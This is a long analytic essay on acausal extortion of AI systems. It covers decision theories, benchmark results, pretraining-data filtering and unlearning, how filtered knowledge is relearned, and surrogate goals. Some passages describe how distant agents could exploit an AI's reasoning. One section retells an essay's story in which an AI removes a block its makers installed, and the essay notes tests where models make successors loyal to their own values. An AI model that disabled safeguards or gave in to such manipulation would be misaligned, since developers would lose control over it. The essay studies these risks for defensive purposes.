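Let p be the agent's credence that the predictor expected it to take box A. A CDT agent treats the contents as fixed, so it values box A at 3 − 4p dollars and box B at 4p − 1. These values add up to 2, so at least one box seems to be worth $1 or more, and the agent plays. If the predictor is always right, the agent loses $1 every time. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, the agent loses 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $3, or 60 cents a round on average. The predictor profits if it is right more than 75 per cent of the time. An EDT agent declines, because taking either box would be evidence that the loss is in it.

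A CDT agent has some defences. If it could choose by a coin toss that the predictor couldn't foresee, it would gain $1 a round on average. It would also commit to never playing if it could do so before the predictor studied it.

A distant agent can't offer anyone boxes or collect the money, so this case doesn't prove that anyone could exploit an AI without contact. The closest remote equivalent is the CDT agent that obeys because it thinks it is a simulated copy, though it would ignore a threat that depended only on correlation. The same system could therefore count as safe under Yudkowsky's exception and as exploitable according to Nguyen and her colleagues, depending on the threat it faces.

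An agent can also lose money by reasoning badly about its own copies, even with no predictor involved. Casper illustrates this with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and researchers toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after making her forget the first waking. "Halfers" say that on waking she should put the chance of heads at one half, while "thirders" say one third, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads.

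On Sunday, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that pays her $16 on tails and costs her $13 on heads. Each time she wakes, he offers another that pays $11 on heads and costs $9 on tails. If she is a halfer who follows CDT, she accepts every bet because each looks favourable. If the coin lands heads, she loses $13 and wins $11. If it lands tails, she wins $16 and loses $9 twice, so she is $2 worse off either way. She goes wrong by evaluating each waking bet separately, although she will make the same decision every time she wakes. An EDT agent takes this into account and rejects the waking bets, but Casper describes a different set of bets on which an EDT agent is certain to lose.

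These cases are more realistic for AI systems than for people. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI's code or weights (the numbers set in training). They expect AIs to often face situations that people know only from thought experiments. An AI that runs as many instances with no shared memory is already in a position much like Beauty's.

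### Why greater intelligence might not correct the flaw

Nguyen, Cooper and Oesterheld doubt that an intelligent AI would notice such losses and change how it reasons. A CDT agent that can influence how its successors make decisions will want them to follow something like CDT, so an AI that starts out favouring the theory can get stuck with it.

Suppose a CDT agent designs a successor on Monday. It wants the successor to take one box in any Newcomb's problem where the predictor first examines the successor on Tuesday, because the design will causally affect that prediction. If the predictor made its prediction on Sunday, the design can't affect it, so the agent wants the successor to take both boxes. The successor therefore avoids CDT's flaw with predictors that examine it later, but keeps the flaw with all others. It keeps the flaw in acausal dealings with distant agents, because nothing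 an AI on Earth does can causally affect what they predict.

The application describes a second way CDT could persist, through its influence on people. Few people know much about decision theory, and it is easier to ask a language model about it than to find an expert, so AIs that favour CDT might persuade the people who train later AIs. The authors add that much of this applies to other decision theories too. Developers might also choose CDT deliberately, because AIs that cooperate with their own copies may be harder to use as checks on one another. The authors accept that this could be reasonable for particular systems, if developers do it carefully.

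Casper proposes a more general Achilles Heel hypothesis, that even a superintelligent system could have a flaw in its decision-making that leads to obviously bad choices when an adversary exploits it. To count as an Achilles heel, a flaw must be possible to introduce through design or training, persist over time, and cause failures in rare situations while doing little harm in ordinary ones. An AI could do excellent scientific work for years without meeting a predictor who wanted to cheat it, so its successes would be weak evidence that it had no such flaw. Casper's survey of thought experiments and learning methods supports the possibility of such flaws, but not any estimate of how common they are.

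According to Casper, the kind of feedback an AI learns from can determine which flaw it acquires. Suppose an AI plays Newcomb's problem many times. If it sees only what it won, it learns that taking one box pays better, which pushes it towards EDT. If it also compares its winnings with what was in the box it left behind, it learns that taking both would always have paid $1,000 more, which pushes it towards CDT.

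Casper suggests that developers could use some Achilles heels to keep control of an AI. One of his examples is the AI's belief that it may be in a simulation, which Nelson hoped to encourage. But probable environment hacking exploits the same belief, so a developer who encouraged it would also make the AI easier for a distant agent to influence. Casper notes that the belief might fade if nobody ever intervened.

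A developer could also create an Achilles heel by restricting what an AI knows. An AI that is very capable in general but has never seen a serious discussion of distant threats would perform normally until it thought of such a threat.

### Knowing the threat but not the reply

The AI most at risk is one that thinks of the threat but misses the reasons to disregard it. Suppose an ordinary AI has a 90 per cent chance of coming across the idea or inventing it. If it does, it has a 95 per cent chance of finding a good reason to refuse. Its chance of giving in is 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5 per cent.

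A filter would probably lower both the AI's chance of thinking of the threat and its chance of finding a good reply. If those chances fell to 30 per cent and 50 per cent, the AI's chance of giving in would rise to 15 per cent. If the chance of finding a good reply stayed at 50 per cent, the filter would make the AI safer only if it cut the chance of thinking of the threat to below 9 per cent.

These figures are invented, but they illustrate that a defender of restriction has to show that the filter hides the threat much more thoroughly than it hides the replies. That may be hard, because the same forum threads often contain both. An AI might also find the threat easier to reinvent than the replies, because the threat requires imagining only one simulator, while some of the best replies require thinking about rival simulators, bluffing and the effects of a general policy.

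### What current models understand

The main test of how well language models reason about such matters is a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, now called DTBench, which Oesterheld and colleagues published in December 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends in a given case. Random guessing would get 40 per cent of these right. Another 130 are about attitudes, such as whether the model itself recommends taking one box. In the 2024 study, models that did better on the first kind of question tended to favour EDT more on the second. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* recounts that the tendency to take one box also rose with general capability.

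Models have improved greatly since then. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answers 98 per cent of the capability questions correctly, with another Anthropic model answering those it refused. The Manifund application's statement that AI systems are bad at reasoning about decision theory is therefore out of date, at least for questions of this type. Failure to understand the theories is unlikely to make a current model trained on ordinary data vulnerable, but it might do so for a model whose developers had filtered out decision theory.

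Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also replicates the link between understanding and attitude in the company's recent models. Understanding and agreement with EDT both increased when the models had more computing time to think. In August 2026, the benchmark's creators reported a correlation of 0.97 between capability and rejecting CDT across Anthropic's models, compared with 0.55 across OpenAI's. They don't know the cause, but one suggestion is that Anthropic trains its models on more text from LessWrong or influenced by it.

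If better reasoning leads models from CDT to EDT, it may also make them readier to comply with distant threats, which would favour restriction. But DTBench can't show whether models are moving towards EDT or FDT, because the two theories give the same answer to nearly all of its questions, and they can disagree about blackmail. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in 100 out of 100 trials when asked which theory they preferred. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* describes an informal test in which models chose to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to smoke in the lesion case, as FDT recommends, though some versions of EDT also recommend smoking.

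Individual attitude scores also need careful interpretation, because some questions measure more than attitude. Emery Cooper gives an example in a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a LessWrong post about an earlier Anthropic model. The model was asked whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her code will train an agent to behave more in line with CDT than with EDT. It said no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT might also see no duty to warn. Cooper found 16 questions of this kind among those where the model departed from the EDT answer. On 13 others, it departed from an answer that EDT and FDT share, so its preference for these theories was not fully consistent.

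### Whether models act on what they understand

A model can explain a decision theory and state a preference for it without following it. According to a commenter who ran an informal test in 2026, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes in Newcomb's problem under the default wording but only one when told to ignore what philosophers think. Its choice depended partly on whose opinion it interpreted the question to be about. The model also loses nothing by choosing badly in any of these tests.

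Acting successfully on a decision theory takes further skills. In *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, Chan (2025) studied how models predict one another without contact. A reader replied that the work showed an inclination towards superrationality, but that different models would need additional and possibly quite advanced abilities to collude at a distance. Extortion probably requires such abilities too. An AI may favour EDT and still be unable to predict what any distant agent would do.

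Training can also change a model's inclinations without anyone intending it. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. The model played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. If both cooperated, each earned 1 point, and if both defected, each earned nothing. If only one defected, it earned 2 points and the other lost 1. The researchers sampled 16 attempts at each game and scored each by its average payoff against the others.

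Suppose 12 of the 16 attempts cooperate and 4 defect. Each cooperator meets 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors, so it averages (11 − 4) ÷ 15, or about 0.47 points. Each defector averages 24 ÷ 15, or 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training makes cooperation less likely and defection more likely. This continues until every attempt defects and earns nothing, although each would have earned 1 point if all had cooperated.

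The change extended beyond the games. The model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, while 2 moved the other way. This supports the prediction by Nguyen, Cooper and Oesterheld that training with several agents could make models favour CDT by accident. But the researchers designed the games to produce the effect with few resources. They think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models in games so closely matched to this one, and say other training might easily override the effect.

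The researchers also asked the model whether cooperating with a copy of oneself is irrational. It never agreed before training, but afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 trials. When they asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it still said no every time. In its written reasoning, it appeared to reason its way to the forum's view that cooperation is rational. The model had retained the arguments against its new inclination, and mentioning their source was enough to make it use them. If its developers had filtered LessWrong out of the training data, it might not have had those arguments to recall.

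## Can a topic be removed from a model's knowledge, and would the gap last?

Developers can keep a model largely ignorant of a topic by leaving texts about it out of the training data. Experiments with weapons-related biology and with ordinary medicine show that this can work well and takes little extra computing power. Acausal extortion is harder to keep from a model, because a model that had never read about it might still work it out from other things it knows.

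### How a filter decides what to remove

Developers could erase a topic from a model after training, which researchers call unlearning. But *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites several studies in which a few steps of further training on the topic undid the erasure.

Developers can intervene earlier by filtering the pretraining data. A classifier, usually a much smaller model, scores each document by how likely it is to contain the unwanted material. The developer discards every document that scores above a set threshold and trains the main model from scratch on the rest.

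Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more documents about acausal extortion but also discards more on other subjects. Suppose a collection of a billion documents includes 20,000 on the topic, and the classifier catches 95 per cent of these while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the others. The developer then discards 19,000 documents on the topic and about a million on other subjects, and misses 1,000 on the topic. The wrongly discarded documents tend to come from neighbouring subjects, in this case decision theory, AI safety and the philosophy of mind, so losing them matters more than losing a random million out of the billion, which would make little difference.

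### Three experiments with hazardous knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* filtered pretraining data to produce a model that knew little about biological threats. The filter first searched every document for technical terms such as "pathogen" and kept any document with fewer than two of them, which cleared more than 91 per cent of the data. The strict version removed everything else. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the last phase of training and restored nearly half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model.

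They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tested them with questions about harmless facts that tend to go with dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on the original quiz, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. When the filtered models had to judge each answer separately in another version, they did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss on tests of general knowledge, reading or common sense.

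Anthropic published a similar experiment on knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways of classifying documents. On artificial test documents, the best was a large model with written instructions about what counts as harmful. It was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. The model trained on the resulting data knew slightly more about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones for the test results to carry over. If they are right, a developer has to train a model on the filtered data to judge the filter.

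The smaller classifier alone did better, cutting the model's score on weapons questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model lost a third of its margin above chance, with no significant drop in other subjects. This is a modest effect on a model that knew little about weapons to begin with.

Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens, because a document about something else may contain one dangerous sentence. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The more thorough of their two methods replaced each medical token with a blank placeholder and did not train the model to predict it. The largest model then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

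The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. One of them, when asked health questions in ordinary language, wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Filtering also made the models slightly worse at biology, the nearest subject the researchers wanted to keep, but not at unrelated subjects.

Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging for using it on powerful AI. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a topic from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from a few it finds with a search tool.

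### How easily the gap fills again

A filtered model can still learn what was filtered out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers fine-tuned (further trained) their models on texts related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted learning the material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't give them any of the missing knowledge.

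This resistance looks weaker when measured by the cost of overcoming it. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would now take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had suitable texts. Their own models learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from sentences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the largest model clearly worse at tasks involving viruses, but about $80 of computing restored its performance.

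Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much medical text filtered models needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. They also tried to make relearning harder. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. These are the results for their largest models, which had about a billion parameters.

| What the developers did | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
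|---|---|
| Removed medical documents | 100,000 |
| Removed medical documents, then applied unlearning | 150,000 |
| Removed medical tokens | 230,000 |
| Removed medical documents and suppressed the subject throughout training | 2,090,000 |

A model of this size had trained on some 20 billion tokens, so after simple filtering it needed about one 200,000th as many to catch up. The figures aren't directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because that study tested answers to questions about biological threats, while this one measured how well models predicted medical articles.

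A filter on biological threats works partly because good texts on the subject are scarce. According to *Deep Ignorance*, the collection of documents and test questions it relied on cost more than $200,000 to make. Texts about acausal extortion are free on public forums, so a filter on that topic would not have this advantage.

Few people have a motive to retrain an AI so that a distant agent can extort it. It is more likely that developers will update the model with newer web text without repeating the filter, or that the AI will read about the subject while doing something else. Filtering offers little protection in the second case. *Deep Ignorance* reports that its filtered models answered questions well when given a passage that contained the answer.

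The team found it somewhat reassuring that a person who can find such a passage for a model could read it themselves. That reassurance doesn't apply to acausal extortion, where the AI itself is the potential victim. A developer who relied on filtering would also have to filter the AI's web searches, its users' messages and the documents they ask it to work on.

The same researchers found that circuit breaking was a partial remedy. This method, applied after training, scrambles a model's internal processing of a topic. It stopped their models from answering even when the prompt included a passage with the answer. It is probably the closest current method to an epistemic exclusion, since it interferes with the model's use of an idea as well as its memory of it. But fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the effect, and no combination of defences they tested held up when a model was fine-tuned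 on the topic and then given a passage with the answer.

### Facts and ideas that can be worked out

Weapons knowledge consists largely of specific facts. If a model's training data doesn't include which mutations appeared in a laboratory strain of a virus, the model can't deduce them through more reasoning. Somebody had to do the experiment, and the result appears in a small number of papers that a filter can find.

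Acausal extortion is an argument, and its parts (threats, prediction, copied programs, and copies that don't know what they are) are common knowledge. Lawyers, economists, engineers and psychologists use some of these ideas every day. It seems to follow that an AI could reinvent the threat even if texts about it were filtered from its training data, and that a filter broad enough to prevent this would make the AI much less useful. This is an inference from the structure of the argument. Web searches in October 2026 found no experiment on filtering texts about acausal threats, or about decision theory, from a model's training data.

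The history of the idea offers some support. Elga reached a version of it in 2004 through a puzzle about belief, Nelson in 2007 through a plan to restrain hostile AIs, and Roko in 2010 through worries about a friendly one. In the comments on Arbital, Christiano declines credit for probable environment hacking because he thinks several other people noticed the problem before he wrote about it. These people were hardly independent of one another. Nelson's page has Elga's name in its title, and some of the people Christiano mentions belonged to the same mailing list. Still, they started from different questions, and none of them needed experiments to reach the idea.

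Experiments also show that models can learn things nobody set out to teach them. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, was trained on English documents with an occasional French phrase, but users could still get basic French out of it. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris without worked examples or written reasoning. The paper presents this as a possible obstacle to censoring dangerous knowledge, because hints may remain scattered across the documents a filter keeps.

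That experiment doesn't show that a model would reinvent acausal extortion. The training texts consisted entirely of hints, all pointing to one answer that the model already knew under another name. In ordinary training data, hints about acausal threats would be rare, and the model would have to build a concept it didn't yet have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved whether dangerous abilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that has passed a filter. It also leaves open whether filtering can limit a dangerous ability that is closely tied to a useful one, as attacking computer systems is to defending them. Reasoning about a hostile mind is similarly tied to reasoning about any other mind.

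*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a way to test whether AI systems can make scientific discoveries or only recall them. Researchers would remove a known result from a model, along with the knowledge that leads directly to it, and see whether the model could derive the result again from what was left. To test whether a model would rediscover acausal extortion, developers could train two similar models, one without any texts on the subject, and give both of them problems that involve copies, prediction and powerful strangers. They could then count how often each model arrived at the threat and how often it also found a reason to refuse. Whether a filter makes an AI safer depends on these two probabilities, and so far the only figures for them are invented.

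The test would be hard to run. If the researchers removed too little, a success wouldn't show that the model had invented the idea. Removing game theory and the simulation argument as well would mean testing a model that no developer would want to release.

Filtering has another drawback when the unwanted material is an argument, because the model may then be hard to train to avoid it. Rathi and Radford found that removing medical tokens made it easier to teach a model to decline medical questions while answering others. This is surprising, since a model that had never read about a subject might be expected to recognise it poorly. The model was poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so they think it learned to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. An acausal threat can consist entirely of familiar words and ideas, so a model might not treat it as unfamiliar.

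### Filtering what a model is inclined to do

Even if a filter couldn't stop an AI from thinking of the threat, it might make the AI less inclined to give in. An AI that had read hundreds of stories in which machines submit to a future superintelligence might treat submitting as normal for a machine.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest experiment, reported in *Alignment Pretraining*. They removed most discussion of AI from a model's training data, including fiction about evil machines. The list of terms they used to find it flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining documents. They then tested this model and one trained on all the data in situations where an AI assistant had to choose between a good action and a tempting bad one, such as making its successor loyal to its own values instead of its developers'. The unfiltered model chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time,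 and the filtered one 31 per cent. On questions drawn from textbooks, the rates were 40 and 22 per cent. Adding examples of good conduct worked much better than filtering.

A filter like this would catch many retellings of Roko's basilisk, so it might well make an AI less ready to comply. But the models were small by current standards and only chose between two written options, and none of the results concerned distant agents. The models' choices are also weak evidence about what they could have thought of for themselves.

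However, *Deep Ignorance* discusses two studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. It suggests that filtering may work for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can show without knowing anything in particular. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower kinds of behaviour. Giving in to a distant threat is a narrow kind of behaviour, and the knowledge behind it isn't confined to one field.

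Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe how an AI could scheme or deceive, and Rathi and Radford expect their method to extend to such material, but neither team tested this. Both ideas are closer to the problem of acausal extortion than the work on weapons is, because they concern texts that could make an AI act against its developers. However, they still rely on the dangerous content being in identifiable documents.

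### How the debate adds to the texts

Publicly arguing about what AI systems should not read creates more of that material. Anyone proposing a restriction has to explain the threat, opponents explain it again, and their writing ends up on the web, where developers collect training data. Matolcsi wrote his post partly in the hope that a future AI would read it. Tice and colleagues count technical papers on AI safety among the texts that may train a model to predict misbehaviour by AI.

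Developers could run their filter again on each new collection of text at little expense, but the vocabulary changes. A filter for "basilisk" and "acausal" would catch most of the older forum threads but miss an economics paper that treated the same problem as bargaining between agents who cannot communicate. A developer could filter in secret to avoid adding to the debate, but then nobody outside the company could check whether the filter worked or what else it had removed.

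An AI could also learn from the debate about filtering that someone may have withheld information from it. Even if a filter removed every account of acausal extortion, news reports and papers about filtering in general would remain, and an AI that read them could wonder which subjects its own developers had filtered out.

### Whether an AI would remove a block

An epistemic exclusion, unlike a filter, is also meant to stop a model from reinventing the ideas it was kept from learning. The 2024 essay *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* makes the most detailed case against it, through a story about an AI slightly more intelligent than its makers. In the story, the makers have succeeded in giving the AI harmless goals and blocking it from thinking about distant superintelligences.

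The AI reads *True Names*, a Vernor Vinge story in which hackers hunt an opponent whose slow replies suggest he may be somewhere beyond Earth. The AI sees a resemblance to its own position. Humans can more or less assume that other humans are like themselves, but the AI isn't human and has to check who its makers are. While checking, it notices that something stops it whenever it tries to think about distant superintelligences.

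In the essay's scenario, the AI realises that its makers probably installed the block to protect it. But a distant agent that had already taken control of the AI would have reason to install the same block and pose as the makers. Because the AI cares about the real humans, it feels obliged to find out who installed the block, so it removes it. The makers then have no influence over how the AI defends itself against manipulation. The essay concludes that exclusions are probably "metastable", meaning they last only until something disturbs them.

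The essay's author grants that an exclusion is logically possible, that the argument against it rests on a single imagined case, and that there are many obvious and valid objections to generalising from that case. The author would prefer to give the AI sound defences of its own, a logical immune system in the essay's terms, but admits to having no idea how to do this. The title's claim that exclusion is harder than robustness therefore compares two methods that nobody has built.

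The story also has a gap, because to suspect that a distant agent planted the block, the AI has to think about distant agents, which the block is supposed to prevent. The story works only if the block is strong enough for the AI to notice but too weak to stop that thought. Real blocks may well be like that, because many ordinary lines of thought lead to the question. Circuit breaking is not a reassuring precedent, since it wears off after some unrelated training, although in that case it was researchers who changed the model.

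The AI in the story can also rewrite itself, and it prefers that to consulting anyone. Asking its makers wouldn't settle its doubts, since impostors would give the same answers. But an AI that always stayed reasonably confident that its world was what it seemed, as Christiano recommends, would have much less reason to override a safeguard. If it wrongly believed it was being deceived, overriding the safeguard would destroy something that real people had installed for good reason. Developers could also train the AI to report anything strange in its own thinking without changing it, which would help if the training held.

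The argument applies less well to a filter. A filtered AI encounters no block when it thinks about distant agents, because it only lacks information about them. It might notice a gap, for example when it reads a joke about the basilisk that it can't explain, but that gap looks much like the many others in a model's knowledge.

### Two views on preventing the thought

In a comment on Arbital, Christiano writes that if humans can imagine these scenarios, it seems "pretty futile" to try to stop sophisticated AI systems from considering them. He says he is much more optimistic about straightforward ways of preventing the harm, and he traces his disagreement with Yudkowsky to a larger one about how sophisticated AI systems will work.

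His remark is an opinion in a comment thread, and its only argument is the comparison with humans. That comparison is strong, though, because people came up with these scenarios in their spare time. It would be strange to build an AI that could outthink them in general but never think of these scenarios.

Yudkowsky acknowledges much of the difficulty. A copy of his original proposal, titled *distant SIs*, includes his statement that the design would have to avert "an instrumental pressure" as well as exclude a question. An instrumental pressure is a tendency that arises because it helps with almost any goal, as acquiring money does for people. Understanding its surroundings helps an AI with almost any goal, so it will tend to look for the causes of what it observes without being told to. An exclusion would have to withstand that tendency for as long as the AI kept learning, and the tendency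 would be stronger in a more capable AI.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that a capable AI would naturally come to the question, but they differ on whether developers could do anything about it. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI limited by its goals, and he seems to have hoped those goals might also limit its curiosity. Neither had a design to test, and the systems developers have since built learn mostly from human writing, which includes a lot of speculation about aliens.

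### A gap that lasts only for a while

A restriction can be useful without being permanent, and Yudkowsky meant his restriction to last only until developers could trust the AI. A filter that delayed the thought by a few years might cover that whole period.

While the gap lasts, a filter protects only an AI that would understand the threat if it read about it but wouldn't think of it unprompted. A weaker AI is safe without the filter because it can't follow the argument, and a more capable one could invent the argument itself. Many people are in the middle range, since far more have understood Roko's argument than could have devised it. But nobody has measured how long AI systems stay there. Current models already answer nearly all the factual questions in DTBench correctly, so they have reached the lower end of the range. Locating the upper end would require an experiment like the one *Unlearning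 as Ablation* describes.

If a restriction is temporary, the ease of relearning is an advantage. A developer who came to trust a model could teach it the missing material, along with the best replies to it, using a tiny fraction of the original training. Maiwald and colleagues also describe a technique that confines knowledge of a topic to a small set of parameters during training. The developer can then delete those parameters in one version of the model and keep them in another. This allows the developer to compare an informed AI with an uninformed one before deciding which to use.

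A filter might also make reasoning about acausal extortion easier to detect, because a model that hasn't read about the idea must work it out step by step instead of recalling it. Rathi and Radford expect advanced models that lack knowledge of a subject to reason about it at length in writing, which would give automatic monitors more text to check. This depends on the written reasoning accurately showing how the model reached its conclusion.

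The main risk is that the AI might work out the threat before its developers had taught it the replies. To prevent this, they would have to lift the restriction shortly before the AI could work out the threat on its own. They would need to keep testing filtered versions of the AI to find that point, and each new model might gain this ability during training, before anyone had tested it.

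## What could developers do instead of restricting knowledge?

Developers could let an AI learn about distant threats and instead change how it responds to them. Then they would not have to guess how long a filter will keep working. The available measures guard against different harms. An AI that gives in to a threat may hand over resources or act against its developers, while one that refuses may bring punishment on its simulated copies or on other minds. An AI that believes it is in a simulation may serve the simulator even without a threat.

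| Measure | What it could prevent | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate goals | Harm from punishments | A threatener that knows of the goal and loses nothing by targeting it |
| Better reasoning about decisions | Giving in by mistake | Training that covers the best replies |
| Postponing some inquiries | Learning something that spoils a bargain | An AI that sees the danger before it has the answer |
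| Good examples in the training data | A tendency to give in | Effects that survive later training |
| Designs that limit what beliefs can do | Obeying a supposed simulator | A check that the AI can't get around |

### Giving threateners a harmless target

A surrogate goal is an added goal that threateners can target instead of what the agent or its user really values. Suppose an AI manages Bob's money, and Alice again demands $1,000, threatening to press the button that destroys Bob's $10,000 and costs her $500. Bob makes his AI care as much about Alice burning $500 of her own money as about her pressing the button. Alice can then threaten to burn the $500 instead. If the AI gives in to either threat 60 per cent of the time, the results are as follows.

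| | Alice threatens Bob's money | Alice threatens to burn her own |
|---|---|---|
| The AI pays (60%) | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 |
| The AI refuses (40%) | Alice −$500, Bob −$10,000 | Alice −$500, Bob $0 |
| Average | Alice +$400, Bob −$4,600 | Alice +$400, Bob −$600 |

The arrangement works only if Alice loses nothing by switching threats. Burning the money must cost her no more than pressing the button, and the AI must give in to both threats equally often. If the AI reasoned that burnt money doesn't hurt Bob and paid only 30 per cent of the time, Alice would lose $50 on average and go back to threatening Bob's money. She must also believe that the AI has the surrogate goal.

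Even then, Alice has no reason to switch. Bob could give her one by making his AI slightly less willing to pay when she threatens his own money. If it paid 59 per cent of the time, that threat would earn her $385 on average instead of $400. But if Alice overlooked the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, Bob would have changed how his AI answers real threats and gained nothing.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* that, unlike a commitment never to give in, a surrogate goal doesn't make the threatener worse off. Its designer also doesn't have to judge how strong each side's bargaining position is, which someone would need to do if they offered the threatener a fixed sum to leave them alone.

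### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of giving a language model this goal. The simplest was a prompt that explained the idea and told the model to adopt it. They also fine-tuned a model to answer threats to burn money as it had answered ordinary threats. The third used three separate prompts to have the model detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and answer the translation. The fourth added fine-tuning for the translation step. They kept the prompts separate because a model might be less willing to give in if it knew that no real harm would follow.

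GPT-4 drafted 101 test scenarios, which the researchers filtered and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to pay for a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version of the threat, the company says it will spend money spreading damaging rumours about him, and in the new version it says it will burn the same amount. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to the new threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

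The researchers first had to correct how the models responded to threats. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the task trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers wrote longer instructions to make the models vary their answers more and stop yielding to pointless threats.

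Fine-tuning reproduced the original behaviour most closely, the three-prompt method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. But GPT-3.5 often refused to do the translation step, so only 55 of the 101 scenarios had usable answers.

A model with a surrogate goal might also start protecting money from fire when nobody is threatening to burn it. Oesterheld and colleagues tested for this in 1,216 further scenarios. The three-prompt method changed the models' behaviour by at most 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9 per cent. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 per cent when models reasoned in writing and by more than 10 per cent when they didn't. It also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some standard tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. The other methods had little or no effect on these tests. The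 researchers judged the three-prompt method best overall. All these models were several generations old by 2026.

### Surrogate goals without contact

Lack of contact alone wouldn't stop a surrogate goal from working, because a distant agent that could model an AI well enough to extort it could probably also see that the AI had such a goal. For example, developers might make the AI as averse to the agent running some meaningless computation as to the agent running a suffering mind of the same size. Both would take the same computing power, so the agent would lose nothing by threatening to run the meaningless computation instead.

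The experiment is weak evidence that a surrogate goal would work against a distant agent. Its models responded to stated threats, whereas an AI facing a distant agent has to imagine the threat for itself. It would have to imagine the harmless version of the threat and take it exactly as seriously as the harmful one. A threatener that punishes early AIs by type, without examining any of them closely, would also not notice the surrogate goal.

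Even a perfect surrogate goal leaves the AI as willing to give in as before. Bob still loses $600 on average, and an AI on Earth would still hand over resources. Surrogate goals therefore suit a developer who worries more about the suffering that punishments would cause than about losing resources. They don't help with an AI that obeys a simulator because it believes the simulator is its programmer.

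### Better reasoning without a preferred theory

Nguyen would rather make AI systems competent at decision theory than push them towards a particular view. She regards such steering as a last resort because nobody knows which theory is correct, or whether an objectively correct one exists. Current models already answer nearly all of DTBench's factual questions correctly, so further training would have to teach them to find the relevant considerations unprompted and act on them.

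For example, developers could present a model with unfamiliar threats and reward it for working out what each decision theory recommends, whether the threatener might be bluffing, and whether others might make the opposite demand. They would grade the model's reasoning without rewarding it for favoring a particular theory.

A small improvement in an AI's ability to find good replies to threats could make it give in much less often. In the invented example, the AI has a 90 per cent chance of thinking of a threat and a 95 per cent chance of finding a good reply, so it gives in 4.5 per cent of the time. If training raised its chance of finding the reply to 99 per cent, it would give in 0.9 per cent of the time. To match that, a filter would have to cut the chance of thinking of the threat from 90 to 18 per cent without making the AI any worse at finding replies.

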